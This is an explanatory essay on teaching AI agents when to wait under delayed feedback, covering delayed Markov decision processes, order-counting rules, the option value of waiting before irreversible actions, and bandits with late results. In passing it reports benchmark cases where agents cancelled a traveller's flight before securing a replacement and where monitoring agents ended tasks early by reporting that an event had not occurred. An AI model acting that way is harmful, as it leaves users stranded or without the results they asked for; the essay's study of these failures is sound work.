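# Teaching AI agents when to wait under delayed feedback

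## What it means for an agent to wait

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses an action. One of its choices is to wait, which means deliberately letting the environment run for a time without intervening before observing it again. This choice matters when the results of actions are delayed. An agent that acts again before its last action has shown its effect makes the same mistake as someone who turns up the heat in a shower, feels that the water is still cold, turns it up further and is soon scalded.

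The problem has become practical with language-model agents, which pursue a task over many turns by calling tools and reading what they return. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of test tasks that consist mostly of watching a web page. It describes such agents as acting continuously by default, with more tool calls, page refreshes and searches, and attributes this to an assumption that nothing important changes unless the agent changes it. Its counterexample is a concert whose tickets are not yet on sale, where reloading the page will not make the sale start sooner.

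### Agents, steps and rewards

Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores called rewards. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) describes the basic cycle. At each step, the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, partly because of the action and partly because of outside causes, and the agent receives a reward for what just happened. A step is one decision and does not necessarily last a fixed amount of real time. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to end.

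*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze in which the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step, so that the shortest way out scores best. This reward penalizes standing still as much as walking, which is harmless in a maze. But a designer who uses the same scheme for a task with slow results penalizes the agent for waiting, perhaps without meaning to.

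The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. A person can write the rule by hand ("if the load is high, add a server"), or training can produce it by making actions that led to high reward more likely and other actions less likely.

The usual mathematical form of all this is the Markov decision process. It has four main ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the earlier history adds nothing. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number below one, multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future, so the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

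In this model, each action produces one transition, and no time passes between actions. That suits chess, where the pieces stay put while a player thinks. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) objects that researchers also use the model for tasks where the environment keeps changing, and make it work with tricks such as pausing the simulator while the agent chooses.

A designer can still let an agent wait by including "do nothing" in its list of actions. *Let it Cook* (Watson, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) adds a wait action and a list of durations to the ordinary Markov decision process. In its simulated kitchen, an agent with a soup that needs 18 steps on the stove can commit to waiting for 5 or 15 of them without looking in between. The aim is to save the agent effort, and the agent can see how many steps the soup still needs. Many agents have no such countdown. Some also have no wait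 action, so they can only do something or quit.

### Three kinds of delay

Results can be late because the agent sees the state late, because its action takes effect late, or because the reward arrives late.

A driver using a traffic map that is five minutes old may turn off to avoid a jam that has already cleared. This is a delay in observing the state. In the notation of *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026), when the delay is k steps, the agent's observation at time t comes from the state at time t − k.

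With a shower tap, the delay is between an action and its effect. The bather feels the water's current temperature, but turning the tap changes it only later. An action chosen at time t takes effect at time t + k, where k is the delay.

A student who sits an exam in June and gets the mark in August has finished the task, but the reward is delayed. Liotet distinguishes this from sparse reward, such as when a chess program receives a single 1 or 0 at the end of the game because grading each move is too hard. According to Liotet, delayed reward mostly slows learning and does less harm to the agent's eventual performance. It also makes credit assignment harder, which means working out which earlier decisions deserve credit or blame for a later outcome.

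Delayed observations and delayed actions are mathematically the same problem. In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021) give the example of a self-driving car, which needs time to recognise a hazard and more time to carry out the decision to brake. In both cases, the agent has to choose an action for a state it cannot yet see, and it helps to know the last observed state and the pending actions, meaning those already taken whose results have not yet shown. Treating this information as the state gives an ordinary Markov decision process, though a much larger one. If there are |A| possible actions and the delay is m steps, each original state becomes |A|^m states. With two possible actions and a ten-step delay, the number of states is multiplied by 1,024.

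Delay alone, however, is no reason to wait. Derman and colleagues analyze a two-state environment that switches states with probability p at each step, whatever the agent does. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the state when it is executed, and 0 otherwise. With a delay of m steps, the best fixed rule earns (1 + (2p − 1)^m)/2 per step on average. For p = 0.9, that is 0.90 with a one-step delay and about 0.70 with a four-step delay. Waiting would not recover the lost reward, because the next action would be delayed just as long. Waiting helps only when a pending result will give the agent information it needs for its next decision.

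### An agent that orders servers

An operations agent, for example, might keep a website responsive by reading the load on the site's servers and using a tool to order more. New servers show up in its readings four minutes after the order. This interval is the feedback delay, the time between an action and the moment the agent can see its result. Here the delay combines slow action with slow observation, because the machines have to start, install their software and take over some of the traffic, and then the monitoring has to register the change. Some of the reward is also late, since the bill for any unneeded servers comes at the end of the month.

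When traffic rises and the load gets too high, the agent orders servers. The order doesn't affect the agent's readings for four minutes, so the load is still too high when it checks again shortly afterwards. A policy based on the readings alone will therefore order again.

Ordinary automation without a language model has the same fault. Huawei Cloud's help page *What Is a Cooldown Period?* describes how it happens with rented servers. A new machine needs two or three minutes to configure itself, and during that time alarms keep firing, each adding another machine. Once all the machines are working, the load is too low, so the system starts removing them.

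People do it too. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, explains the error by comparing a hammer with a restaurant. "If the nail sticks out, hit it, then check again" is a perfectly good rule for hammering, because each blow shows at once. Apply the same rule to dinner ("if hungry, order, then check again") and the guest orders another meal each time the waiter passes, and stops only when the first one arrives. Sterman's model of how managers order stock has a term that prevents this. With the parts that concern routine replacement left out, it reads:

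order = a × (desired stock − actual stock) − b × (stock already on order)

If a and b are both 1, the agent orders the whole shortfall once and calculates zero for the next order. If b is 0 instead, it orders the whole shortfall again every time it checks. Sterman tested people on the Beer Distribution Game, in which players manage stocks in a brewery's supply chain with delivery delays. The players failed to account for orders they had placed but not yet received, and their stocks swung widely. Most of them blamed outside events for swings their own orders had caused.

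Language models have had mixed results in that game. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had them play every role. The best set-up, with tuned prompts, shared data and limits on what the agents could order, cut costs by up to 80 percent compared with teams of students. But orders varied considerably between repeated runs, and small early differences grew as they passed through the delays. So a language model can cope with goods in transit, at least with help, but it's unclear whether it will do so reliably.

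Sterman's subtraction counts the servers already on order, which keeps the server agent from ordering the same ones twice. But the agent still doesn't know whether its first order was large enough, because that depends on how much each machine relieves the others and how traffic has changed since. It finds out from the reading after four minutes. If it orders more before then, it is guessing, unless something else has changed.

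### Waiting, abstaining, stopping and thinking longer

An agent that doesn't place a second order may be doing one of several things that can look the same from outside. Suppose the server agent has placed an order, a minute has passed, and the load is still high.

| Choice | What the agent decides | What the server agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | To look again later | Checks the load in three minutes and decides then |
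| Abstaining | Not to act on this task | Tells the operator that it will not order more, because its instructions on spending conflict |
| Stopping | That its work is over | Reports the order as placed and ends its run |
| Thinking longer | To reason more before choosing | Works on from the last reading, which is getting older |

Waiting differs from abstaining, which has its own literature. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as abstaining when it openly refuses, asks for clarification or otherwise withholds a critical action because carrying it out would be wrong, harmful or unjustified. Silently halting halfway does not count. In one of the paper's cases, a traveller asks to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some agents cancelled first, then found that there was no suitable seat, leaving the traveller with no flight. Waiting would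 not have fixed the problem with that request, but it does give the server agent the information it lacks. An agent that refuses to go on after one high reading therefore makes a different kind of mistake from one that orders twice.

Stopping is easy to confuse with waiting because an agent may do either when nothing has happened yet. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues) describes agents built on GPT-5.4 that were supposed to keep watch for an event. Some ended the task by telling the user that the event had not occurred. They had read the page correctly but were wrong to treat "not yet" as a final answer.

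Polling means checking repeatedly whether something has happened yet. It is a form of waiting because it doesn't change the environment, but every check costs money and gives the agent another chance to act rashly.

Thinking longer is different from waiting, but training can easily hide the difference. Most simulators pause the environment while the model reasons, so an agent could deliberate for pages about whether the servers have started and find the reading unchanged. Outside the simulator, time passes while the model reasons. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment where generating text uses up simulated time and messages can arrive while the model is still reasoning. In one task, the agent has to ask some colleagues who will order the cab, and order it itself if nobody has replied after three minutes.

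*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that had trained only with the game paused while it reasoned. In the tests, which used the video games Frogger and Snake, the game advanced each time the model produced a set number of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. If no action was ready by then, the game moved on with a null action. At the fastest setting, the agent lost at least 97 percent of its reward. A null action is not a decision to wait, although the frog sits still in both cases. When the agent finally acts, it may be responding to traffic that has since moved.

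### What there is to learn

Engineers long ago solved the simplest version of this problem for servers with a fixed pause. AWS's manual page *Scaling cooldowns for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* describes a system that, after adding or removing machines, ignores further demands for a set period (five minutes by default) so that the effects of the last change can show. A fixed pause requires no learning, and it may be enough where the delay is known and steady.

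The same page also gives exceptions to the rule. The system replaces a broken server immediately, even during a pause. Five minutes is too long to wait after removing a server, because machines shut down faster than they start. AWS now advises customers against this kind of pause and recommends methods that adjust capacity towards a target and give each new machine its own warm-up time. Engineers who knew the system well worked out these exceptions, but a language-model agent moves between tasks that nobody has written such rules for, and it may have to discover the delays as it works.

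To learn that doing nothing is sometimes the right move, an agent needs a training environment that changes while it is idle, or waiting will never achieve anything. It also needs a wait action and some record of what it has already set in motion, and the episode has to last long enough for the late result to arrive and count. Such training is meant to correct action bias, a tendency to act where doing nothing would have been better, but it can overshoot into passivity, where the agent waits or abstains although it should have acted. The training therefore also has to include cases in which waiting is a mistake, such as a machine failing while a server agent sits out its four minutes.

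## Working out when waiting is the better choice

Designers need to know when waiting is right before they train an agent to do it. Otherwise, they can't tell a patient agent from a slow one. For many tasks, they can work out on paper when the agent should wait, based on what it has already started and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

### Counting what is already on the way

Suppose the website in the server example needs 8 more servers than it has. The agent reads the load every minute and orders enough servers to cover the shortage it calculates. New servers show up in the readings four minutes after the order. At minute 0 the agent orders 8. At minutes 1, 2 and 3 the reading hasn't changed, so it orders 8 more each time. By minute 4, when the first 8 appear, it has ordered 32. The shortage is over and the agent stops ordering, but 24 more servers arrive over the next three minutes,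 and none of them are needed.

An agent that uses Sterman's subtraction also orders 8 at minute 0, but nothing at minutes 1, 2 and 3. It looks patient, although its rules contain no pause. If traffic jumps at minute 2 and the shortage grows to 11, it orders 3 more immediately. A fixed five-minute pause would block that order.

Ordering more cautiously is a poor substitute for subtracting pending orders from the shortage. For example, an agent might ignore its pending orders but order only a quarter of the shortage each minute. It orders 2 servers at each of the first four readings, then fewer each minute until the shortage disappears at minute 7. Counting fractions of a server, it ends up with 11 instead of the 8 it needed, and it gets those 8 three minutes later than the agent that subtracts.

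People tend to subtract some of what they have on order. Sterman estimated from the play of 44 people in the Beer Distribution Game that they took account of 34 percent of their pending orders on average. Only five of them counted more than two thirds. A server agent with the same habit would do better than one that forgets its orders completely, but would still order more than twice what it needs:

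| Share of pending orders subtracted | Minute 0 | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Total ordered | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 24 |
| 34 percent | 8 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 19.1 | 11.1 |
| All | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The habit was expensive in the game. Sterman used simulation to find the lowest-cost settings for his ordering rule, and the players' teams had costs averaging ten times as high as the rule's. The best settings were to subtract everything on order and order the whole remaining shortage at once. Reacting fast is safe when the agent subtracts everything on order, because it cannot then react twice to the same shortage.

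Two players who ran factories show the difference. One ignored pending orders and, with a three-week delay, ordered about two thirds of the shortage every week until the stock reached nearly three times the intended level. The other faced a much bigger surge in demand but counted everything on order. This player began cutting orders while the backlog was still growing, because enough beer was already on the way.

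Long and colleagues found that language models with no special training for the game also systematically neglect goods on order. When they had a model make each decision 10 or 100 times and took the most common answer, the orders were no steadier, because the model mostly repeated the same faulty reasoning. Showing the models how much was on order also helped little, and often made the swings worse. A designer may therefore do better to have the ordering tool subtract pending orders from the shortage it reports than to list the orders and leave the arithmetic to the model.

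Subtracting pending orders also relies on those orders being fulfilled. If a server fails to start, its order would stay on the list and the agent would count it forever. Each entry needs an expected arrival time, after which the agent checks what happened and removes the entry if the server isn't coming.

### The general method and its cost

The subtraction is a special case of adding the pending actions to the state, which works for any task with a known delay. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, proved that a decision process with delays reduces to one without delays that differs only in the number of states. Their results cover late observations, late actions and late costs, with delays of constant or random length. For a constant delay of d steps, the enlarged state at time t is

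x(t) = (s(t − d), a(t − d), …, a(t − 1)),

which is the last state the agent has observed, followed by everything it has done since. *AIM-Bench*, a set of tests for language models as inventory managers, uses the same kind of list for beer in transit: *AIM-Bench* (2025) writes it as the last L orders, where L is the delivery time.

The best policy for the enlarged problem is also the best policy for the delayed one. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) points out that ordinary learning algorithms therefore work on the enlarged problem without modification. Waiting needs no special treatment because "do nothing" is one of the actions, and it is the right one whenever it leads to the highest expected reward given the last observation and the list.

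The number of enlarged states grows exponentially with the number of decisions that fit into the delay, so an agent that checks more often has a harder planning problem. New servers take four minutes to arrive. If the server agent can order 0 to 8 servers every minute, four orders can be outstanding, and there are 9⁴ = 6,561 possible lists of outstanding orders for each load reading. If it can order every ten seconds, 24 orders can be outstanding, and there are about 8 × 10²² possible lists.

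The agent often doesn't need the full list. Sterman's rule uses only the total number on order. The agent needs the individual entries when timing matters, for example when a burst of traffic will end in two minutes and the servers on order won't arrive for three.

Neural networks also don't need to store a separate entry for every list of pending actions. *Revisiting State Augmentation methods for Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Delays* (Nath, Baranwal and Khadilkar, 2021) feeds the pending actions into a network as additional input, which grows in proportion to the delay. Likewise, each pending action adds one line of text for a language-model agent to read, though the problem can still be hard to solve even when its description is short.

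In *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Walsh, Nouri and colleagues (2007) studied the case where the delay is constant and the agent knows it. They proved that for some tasks, no equivalent delay-free version avoids the exponential growth. They also proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The proof uses the similarity between acting under a delay and planning blindfolded. With a delay of k steps, the agent may have to choose k actions before it sees the result of the first, and the best choice for each depends on all the others.

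### An agent that always waits

An agent can avoid the enlarged state by never having more than one pending action. Walsh and colleagues define a "wait agent", which takes an action, waits k steps until it can see the result, and then takes the action that would be best if there were no delay. If the environment does not change during the wait, the last state the agent observed is still the current one when it chooses its next action. The wait agent is a general version of the fixed pause that AWS uses for servers.

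The wait agent is slow because it acts only once every k + 1 steps, where k is the delay. With a five-step delay, it takes about sixty steps to make ten moves through a maze.

Walsh and colleagues tested the wait agent against other agents in small simulated worlds, with delays of up to 25 steps. In a W-shaped maze where each step subtracted one point, the wait agent did well, but scored below the best possible whenever there was any delay. Agents that treated the old observation as current did much worse with long delays. The exit was at the top of the middle branch, and these agents had trouble telling when to start going up, so they went back and forth between the outer branches. The wait agent still beat them when 30 percent of moves went in a wrong direction.

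In "Puddle World", an agent has to cross an area with two puddles and loses many points for each step spent in one. The wait agent did poorly there when delays were long, because it stopped to wait for its results wherever it was, including in the puddles. A server agent would do something similar if it waited to see the effect of a small repair while the whole website was down.

In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The researchers could not use the wait agent there, because a car with momentum keeps rolling while its driver does nothing. For many delays, one of the agents that ignored the delay came close to the best performer, because each push changes the car's position and speed so little that an old observation is still nearly right. A designer should check whether old observations stay this accurate before building anything more elaborate.

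When delays are very long, an agent that waits for each result before acting again will hardly act at all. *Asymptotic Optimality of Semi-Open-Loop Policies in Markov Decision Processes* analyses systems with one slow control and one immediate control. As the slow control's delay grows, a policy that plans it in advance, without regard to the current state, gets close to the best possible result if the immediate control still responds to what happens. For example, a company might buy its own machines months ahead based on a forecast, then rent servers by the hour when the forecast turns out wrong.

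### Predicting the present

Walsh and colleagues' own answer to the delay was to have the agent work out where it must be by now. Their algorithm, Model Based Simulation, has four steps:

1. Build a simplified model of the environment in which every action always has its most likely result.
2. Find the best policy for this model as if there were no delay.
3. Start from the last observed state and apply the pending actions one after another, which gives an estimate of the present state.
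4. Take the action that the policy recommends for the estimated state.

For the server agent, the last observed state is a shortage of 8 servers and the pending action is an order for 8. Running the order through the model brings the shortage to zero, so the best action is to do nothing. Sterman's subtraction is therefore the same algorithm with a very simple model, in which every order adds exactly the number of servers ordered.

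If actions always have the same results, the estimate is exact, and Model Based Simulation finds the best policy in polynomial time. It therefore gets around the hardness result for this class of tasks. If each action has some chance δ of a result other than the likeliest, the error in the computed value is at most

γδR / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward for a single step and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, an agent can collect at most 10 points in total. For δ = 0.01 the error is at most 0.9, which is a useful guarantee. For δ = 0.1 it is at most 9, which guarantees almost nothing.

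The algorithm did much better in practice than this bound suggests. In the maze where 30 percent of moves went wrong, it did about as well as the best learner using the enlarged state, which became too slow to run for delays above five steps. It also did best in Mountain Car, and in Puddle World it beat the agents that ignored the delay.

In these tests the agent learned its model from experience. Model Based Simulation needs a finite number of states, so a designer has to divide a continuous environment into cells. Derman and colleagues point out that this rules out tasks as large as Atari video games. Their own algorithm, Delayed-Q, also predicts the state in which its action will take effect, but works with the original states. In 39 of 42 experiments, which included Atari games and delays of up to 25 steps, Delayed-Q beat both a standard learner that ignored the delay and one that used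 the enlarged state.

*Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) still sorts the field into methods that add pending actions to the state, methods that predict the state, and methods for delays that are random or hard to observe. Random delays have received the least attention, according to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025). Agents also usually face random delays outside a simulator, where a server expected to take four minutes may take three or nine.

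An agent using Model Based Simulation treats its best guess about the present as a fact, so it never has a reason to wait and find out whether the guess is right. A wrong guess does little harm if the agent can correct it later, but it can do serious harm if the next action is irreversible.

### Waiting before an irreversible action

Suppose an agent has prepared an email offering a discount to all of a company's customers. It has asked the head of sales whether the discount is allowed, and the answer will take three days. The agent puts the chance of a yes at 0.6. Sending the email gains the company 100 if the discount is allowed, but loses it 100 if not, because the company would still have to honour the offer. Nobody can recall the email once it is sent. Each day of delay costs 5 in lost sales.

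An agent that took the likeliest answer for granted would send the email immediately. On average this gains

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.

If it waits, it sends the email after a yes and drops it after a no. It pays for three days of delay in both cases, so on average it gains

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 3 × 5 = 45.

Waiting is better by 25. If each day of delay subtracts c instead of 5, waiting yields 60 − 3c, which is more than the 20 from not waiting as long as c is below about 13.3.

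The general rule is simpler than the example. Let p be the chance of a yes, G the gain, L the loss and C the total cost of the delay. Acting now is worth pG − (1 − p)L, and waiting is worth pG − C. The gain appears in both, so it cancels, and waiting beats acting when

C < (1 − p)L.

The agent should therefore compare the loss from the delay with the loss it expects to avoid by waiting. The size of the gain doesn't affect this comparison, because the agent collects the gain either way. The gain matters only in deciding whether to wait for the email at all, since the agent loses nothing by giving up. The email is worth waiting for only if pG is greater than C.

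With a delay that costs 15 in total, the best choice depends on p as follows:

| Chance of a yes | Send now | Wait for the answer | Drop it now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −80 | −5 | 0 | Drop it |
| 0.30 | −40 | 15 | 0 | Wait |
| 0.60 | 20 | 45 | 0 | Wait |
| 0.80 | 60 | 65 | 0 | Wait |
| 0.95 | 90 | 80 | 0 | Send |

Waiting is best when the chance of a yes is between 0.15 and 0.85. An agent that cannot tell whether the chance is 0.5 or 0.7 doesn't need to find out, because it should wait in both cases. For the same reason, people writing test cases can often establish the right answer from rough estimates.

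The same rule covers reversible actions if L stands for the cost of undoing them. If the company could withdraw the discount at a cost of 10, waiting would avoid an expected loss of only 4, which doesn't justify a delay costing 15. The agent can also return an unneeded server at little cost, so when an overloaded website is losing customers, it may be right to order a few extra servers before the next reading arrives.

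Economists worked out this reasoning for decisions about land and factories. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, dealt with the development of natural areas, and Henry reached a similar result in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in its simplest form. The owner of a piece of land can develop it now or later, can't undo the development, and will know by the second period what the land is worth in each condition. Writing B₁ for the later benefit with development and B₀ for the later benefit without it, the value of being able to learn before choosing is

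E[max(B₁, B₀)] − max(E[B₁], E[B₀]),

where E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, and the second is the result of choosing on averages alone. The difference can't be negative, because someone who knows the facts can always make the same choice as before. In the email example it is 60 − 20 = 40. None of this assumes a dislike of risk. The agent that waits counts a loss of 100 exactly as heavily as a gain of 100.

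*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example in which waiting is better even though acting immediately looks profitable. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building it immediately makes an expected profit of $300. The textbook rule is to build whenever the expected profit is positive, but a firm that waits a year and builds only if the price rises makes an expected profit worth $386 today. A firm that builds now loses the chance to decide against building if the price falls, and Pindyck counts this lost chance as one of the costs of building.

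If the factory costs less than $642, however, the firm should build immediately, because the first-year income it would lose by waiting is worth more than the chance to back out. *Investment Under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) develops the theory at length, using the mathematics of financial options, which give their holder the right to buy something later at a fixed price.

Traeger (2014) shows in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that the environmental and financial versions of this value measure different things, although Fisher had argued that they are equivalent. The environmental version is the value of learning to someone who has postponed acting, and the financial version is the net value of postponing. For the email, these are 40 and 25, and the difference is the 15 lost to the delay. A designer deciding whether an agent should wait needs the financial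 value, 25. The environmental value, 40, is the most that the agent should give up to get the answer.

The calculation so far assumes that the head of sales always gives the right answer. If the answer is right 90 percent of the time, waiting is worth 35. At 70 percent, waiting is worth 15, which is less than the 20 from sending the email immediately. The break-even point is 75 percent. So an agent shouldn't delay an important action for a reading that is mostly noise, even if it is due soon.

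It also assumes that the answer will come whether or not the agent acts. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann and Fisher, 1985) calls this "independent learning" and notes that Arrow and Fisher's argument for postponing was about this situation. But sometimes the agent can learn only by acting. For example, waiting won't reveal whether an untested software update works, so it makes more sense to install the update on one machine and wait for the result before installing it on the rest. Bandit theory, the mathematics of choosing among options when trying them is the only way to learn their payoffs, deals with how many such trials to run while earlier results are outstanding.

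### When not to wait

An agent should act without waiting for a result if any of the following is true.

- The result would not change its choice. To check this, a designer can list the possible results and write down what the agent should do after each one. If the action is always the same, the agent should take it now. Sometimes this is true of only part of the action: if the website needs somewhere between 8 and 12 servers, the agent can order 8 immediately and wait before deciding on the other 4. The same goes for cases in which no information is coming, since, as Fisher notes, postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision maker learns nothing in the meantime. The OECD, in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, accordingly requires an opportunity to learn more, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility, before it counts any value for delay.

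- The opportunity will expire first. Pindyck's examples are a mineral lease that is about to run out and a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm. If the opportunity might disappear but doesn't have to, the agent can include the risk in its calculation. In the email example, waiting remains the better choice until the chance of losing the opportunity during the three days reaches about 42 percent.

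- Harm grows in the meantime. Nath and colleagues describe a person who may have caught COVID-19. At the time, confirmation came on average 10.9 days after infection, counting 5.3 days until symptoms and 5.6 more until a confirmed result. Someone who waited that long before isolating could infect many others, while someone who isolated at the first symptoms and turned out to be healthy could simply stop. Harm that grows can also make a short wait right and a slightly longer one wrong. If the delay to the email costs 5 on the first day and doubles every day, three days cost 35, and waiting is still slightly better than sending it immediately. A fourth day would bring the cost to 75, which is more than the email can be expected to earn, so the agent needs to set itself a deadline when it starts waiting.

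## What bandit theory says about acting while results are outstanding

Suppose an agent shows each visitor to a website one of two versions of a page, to get as many sign-ups as possible. It can learn which version works better only by showing them to visitors. This is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In each round, the agent picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs and receives a random payoff from that option.

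Every round spent on a worse option costs reward, and regret adds up that cost. If the best option pays μ* on average and option i pays μᵢ, the gap is Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ, and

expected regret = sum over all i of Δᵢ × (expected number of times the agent picks option i).

If version A signs up 50 percent of visitors and version B 40 percent, the gap is 0.1, so showing B to ten visitors loses one sign-up on average. Picking at random for 100,000 visitors gives a regret of 5,000 sign-ups.

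A standard algorithm called UCB1 gives each option a score and always picks the option with the highest score. The score is the option's average payoff so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / s), where t is the round and s is the number of results from that option. Options with few results get a large bonus, so the agent tries them again before giving up on them. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

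### What late results cost

Now suppose the agent learns whether a visitor signed up only 100 visitors later. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed how to use any algorithm designed for immediate results in this situation. Their method keeps a queue of unused results for each option:

1. Run the algorithm until it picks an option.
2. If that option's queue contains a result, feed it to the algorithm and go back to step 1. This uses up no visitor.
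3. If the queue is empty, show that version to the next visitor, store any results that have come in, and go back to step 2.

This works because sign-ups for the same version are interchangeable. An old result is as informative as a new one, so the algorithm inside runs just as it would without the delay. The only loss comes from step 3, where the agent keeps showing the same version until a result for it arrives. These extra showings of option i can't outnumber Gᵢ, the largest number of its results outstanding at any one time. The regret is therefore at most

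regret without delay + sum over all i of Δᵢ × (expected Gᵢ).

UCB1 doesn't even need the queues. It can calculate its scores from the results that have arrived, and Joulani and colleagues proved that with two options its regret is at most 8 ln n / Δ + 3.5Δ + ΔG after n rounds. With a gap of 0.1 and a delay of 100 rounds, the last term is at most 0.1 × 100 = 10:

| Visitors | Limit on regret without delay | Added by the delay | Regret from picking at random |
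|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 921 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,106 | 10 | 50,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,290 | 10 | 500,000 |

Waiting for each result would be far worse. An agent that shows one page and then turns away the next 100 visitors while it waits reaches only 991 of 100,000 visitors. It gets at most about 500 sign-ups out of a possible 50,000.

The cost of delay is much higher if the payoffs don't come from a fixed distribution. Theorists study the worst case by imagining an adversary who chooses the payoffs to make the agent do badly. Old results are then no substitute for new ones. Joulani and colleagues deal with this by running several copies of the algorithm in turn, so that each copy gets its last result before it has to choose again. A delay of d rounds needs d + 1 copies, and each copy has to learn everything from its own share of the rounds. If the regret without delay is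 at most f(n), the copies together have a regret of at most

(d + 1) × f(n / (d + 1)).

When f grows with √n, as it usually does, this multiplies the regret by √(d + 1), or about 10 for a delay of 100.

An adversary can exploit the delay by changing the payoffs once every d + 1 rounds, so that each block is over by the time its first result arrives. Joulani and colleagues could not prove that this multiplied regret is unavoidable for bandit algorithms. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) reports that later work reduced it. With K options, the near-optimal regret is about √(n(K + d)), compared with √(nK) without delay. A delay of 100 rounds therefore multiplies the regret by about 7 with two options and by 1.4 with a hundred.

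The loss from delay against an adversary can also be written as a separate penalty of about √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) extends this penalty to problems with infinitely many options, such as prices, where similar options have similar payoffs. Its algorithm has to know D in advance. With a delay of 100 for each of 100,000 visitors, √D is about 3,200, and it keeps growing with the number of visitors, unlike the penalty of 10 for random payoffs.

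Even with random payoffs, a delay matters more when there are many options. UCB1 picks whichever option looks best, and it may not find out that the option is poor until a full delay has passed. It then moves to the next one and may wait just as long again. Lancewicki and colleagues proved that this can add a loss proportional to K × d, where K is the number of options and d is the delay. Taking turns among the options still in contention reduces the added loss to about d. Suppose the agent needs 200 results from each of 50 options, with a delay of 100 rounds. Taking turns needs about 50 × 200 + 100 = 10,100 rounds, while UCB1 may need 50 × (200 + 100) = 15,000.

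Delay also matters more when the task is short. *A Bayesian adaptive design for biomarker trials with linked treatments* gives the example of a medical trial where results take six months. If the trial recruits everyone in that time, no result can influence anyone's treatment. Random delays do less harm because some results come early. In *New Adaptive Designs for Delayed Response Models*, Hardwick, Oehmke and Stout (2006) calculated the best possible policy for 100 patients and two treatments whose success rates could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. On average, 50 patients recover without learning and 64.9 recover with immediate results. The policy keeps almost all of this improvement when the average delay equals the time ten new patients take to arrive, and 40 percent of it when the delay equals the time a thousand would take.

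### Adding a wait action

In the standard bandit problem, the agent cannot wait. It must pick an option in every round, even while results are outstanding. Adding a "wait" option with a payoff of zero would not change what the agent does on the sign-up page, because showing either version is better than showing nothing, and the pending results arrive whether or not the agent waits.

This changes when a choice costs money or does harm. Suppose an agent can apply an automatic correction to the bills of 1,000 customers, one customer per round. If the correction is right, each use gains 1. If it is wrong, each use loses 3. A single result settles which it is, and the first result arrives just before the 101st customer. The agent can correct one bill and wait, or it can keep going until it finds out:

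| Chance that the correction is right | Correct one bill, then wait | Keep going | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 539.4 | 480 | Wait |
| 0.75 | 675 | 675 | Equal |
| 0.90 | 810.6 | 870 | Keep going |

With a 60 percent chance of success, each further correction has an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the 99 extra corrections lose 59.4 on average. The agent should wait when the evidence so far gives another use a negative expected payoff. This is the same rule as for the discount email, but waiting now means giving up the expected gain from the customers the agent skips.

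The table assumes that skipped customers are lost. If the agent can go back and correct their bills later, it loses almost nothing by waiting. With a 90 percent chance, correcting one bill and then waiting earns 899.7, compared with 870 for continuing without waiting. Waiting does poorly in bandit theory partly because missed rounds can't be recovered, which is true of website visitors but not of a backlog of bills.

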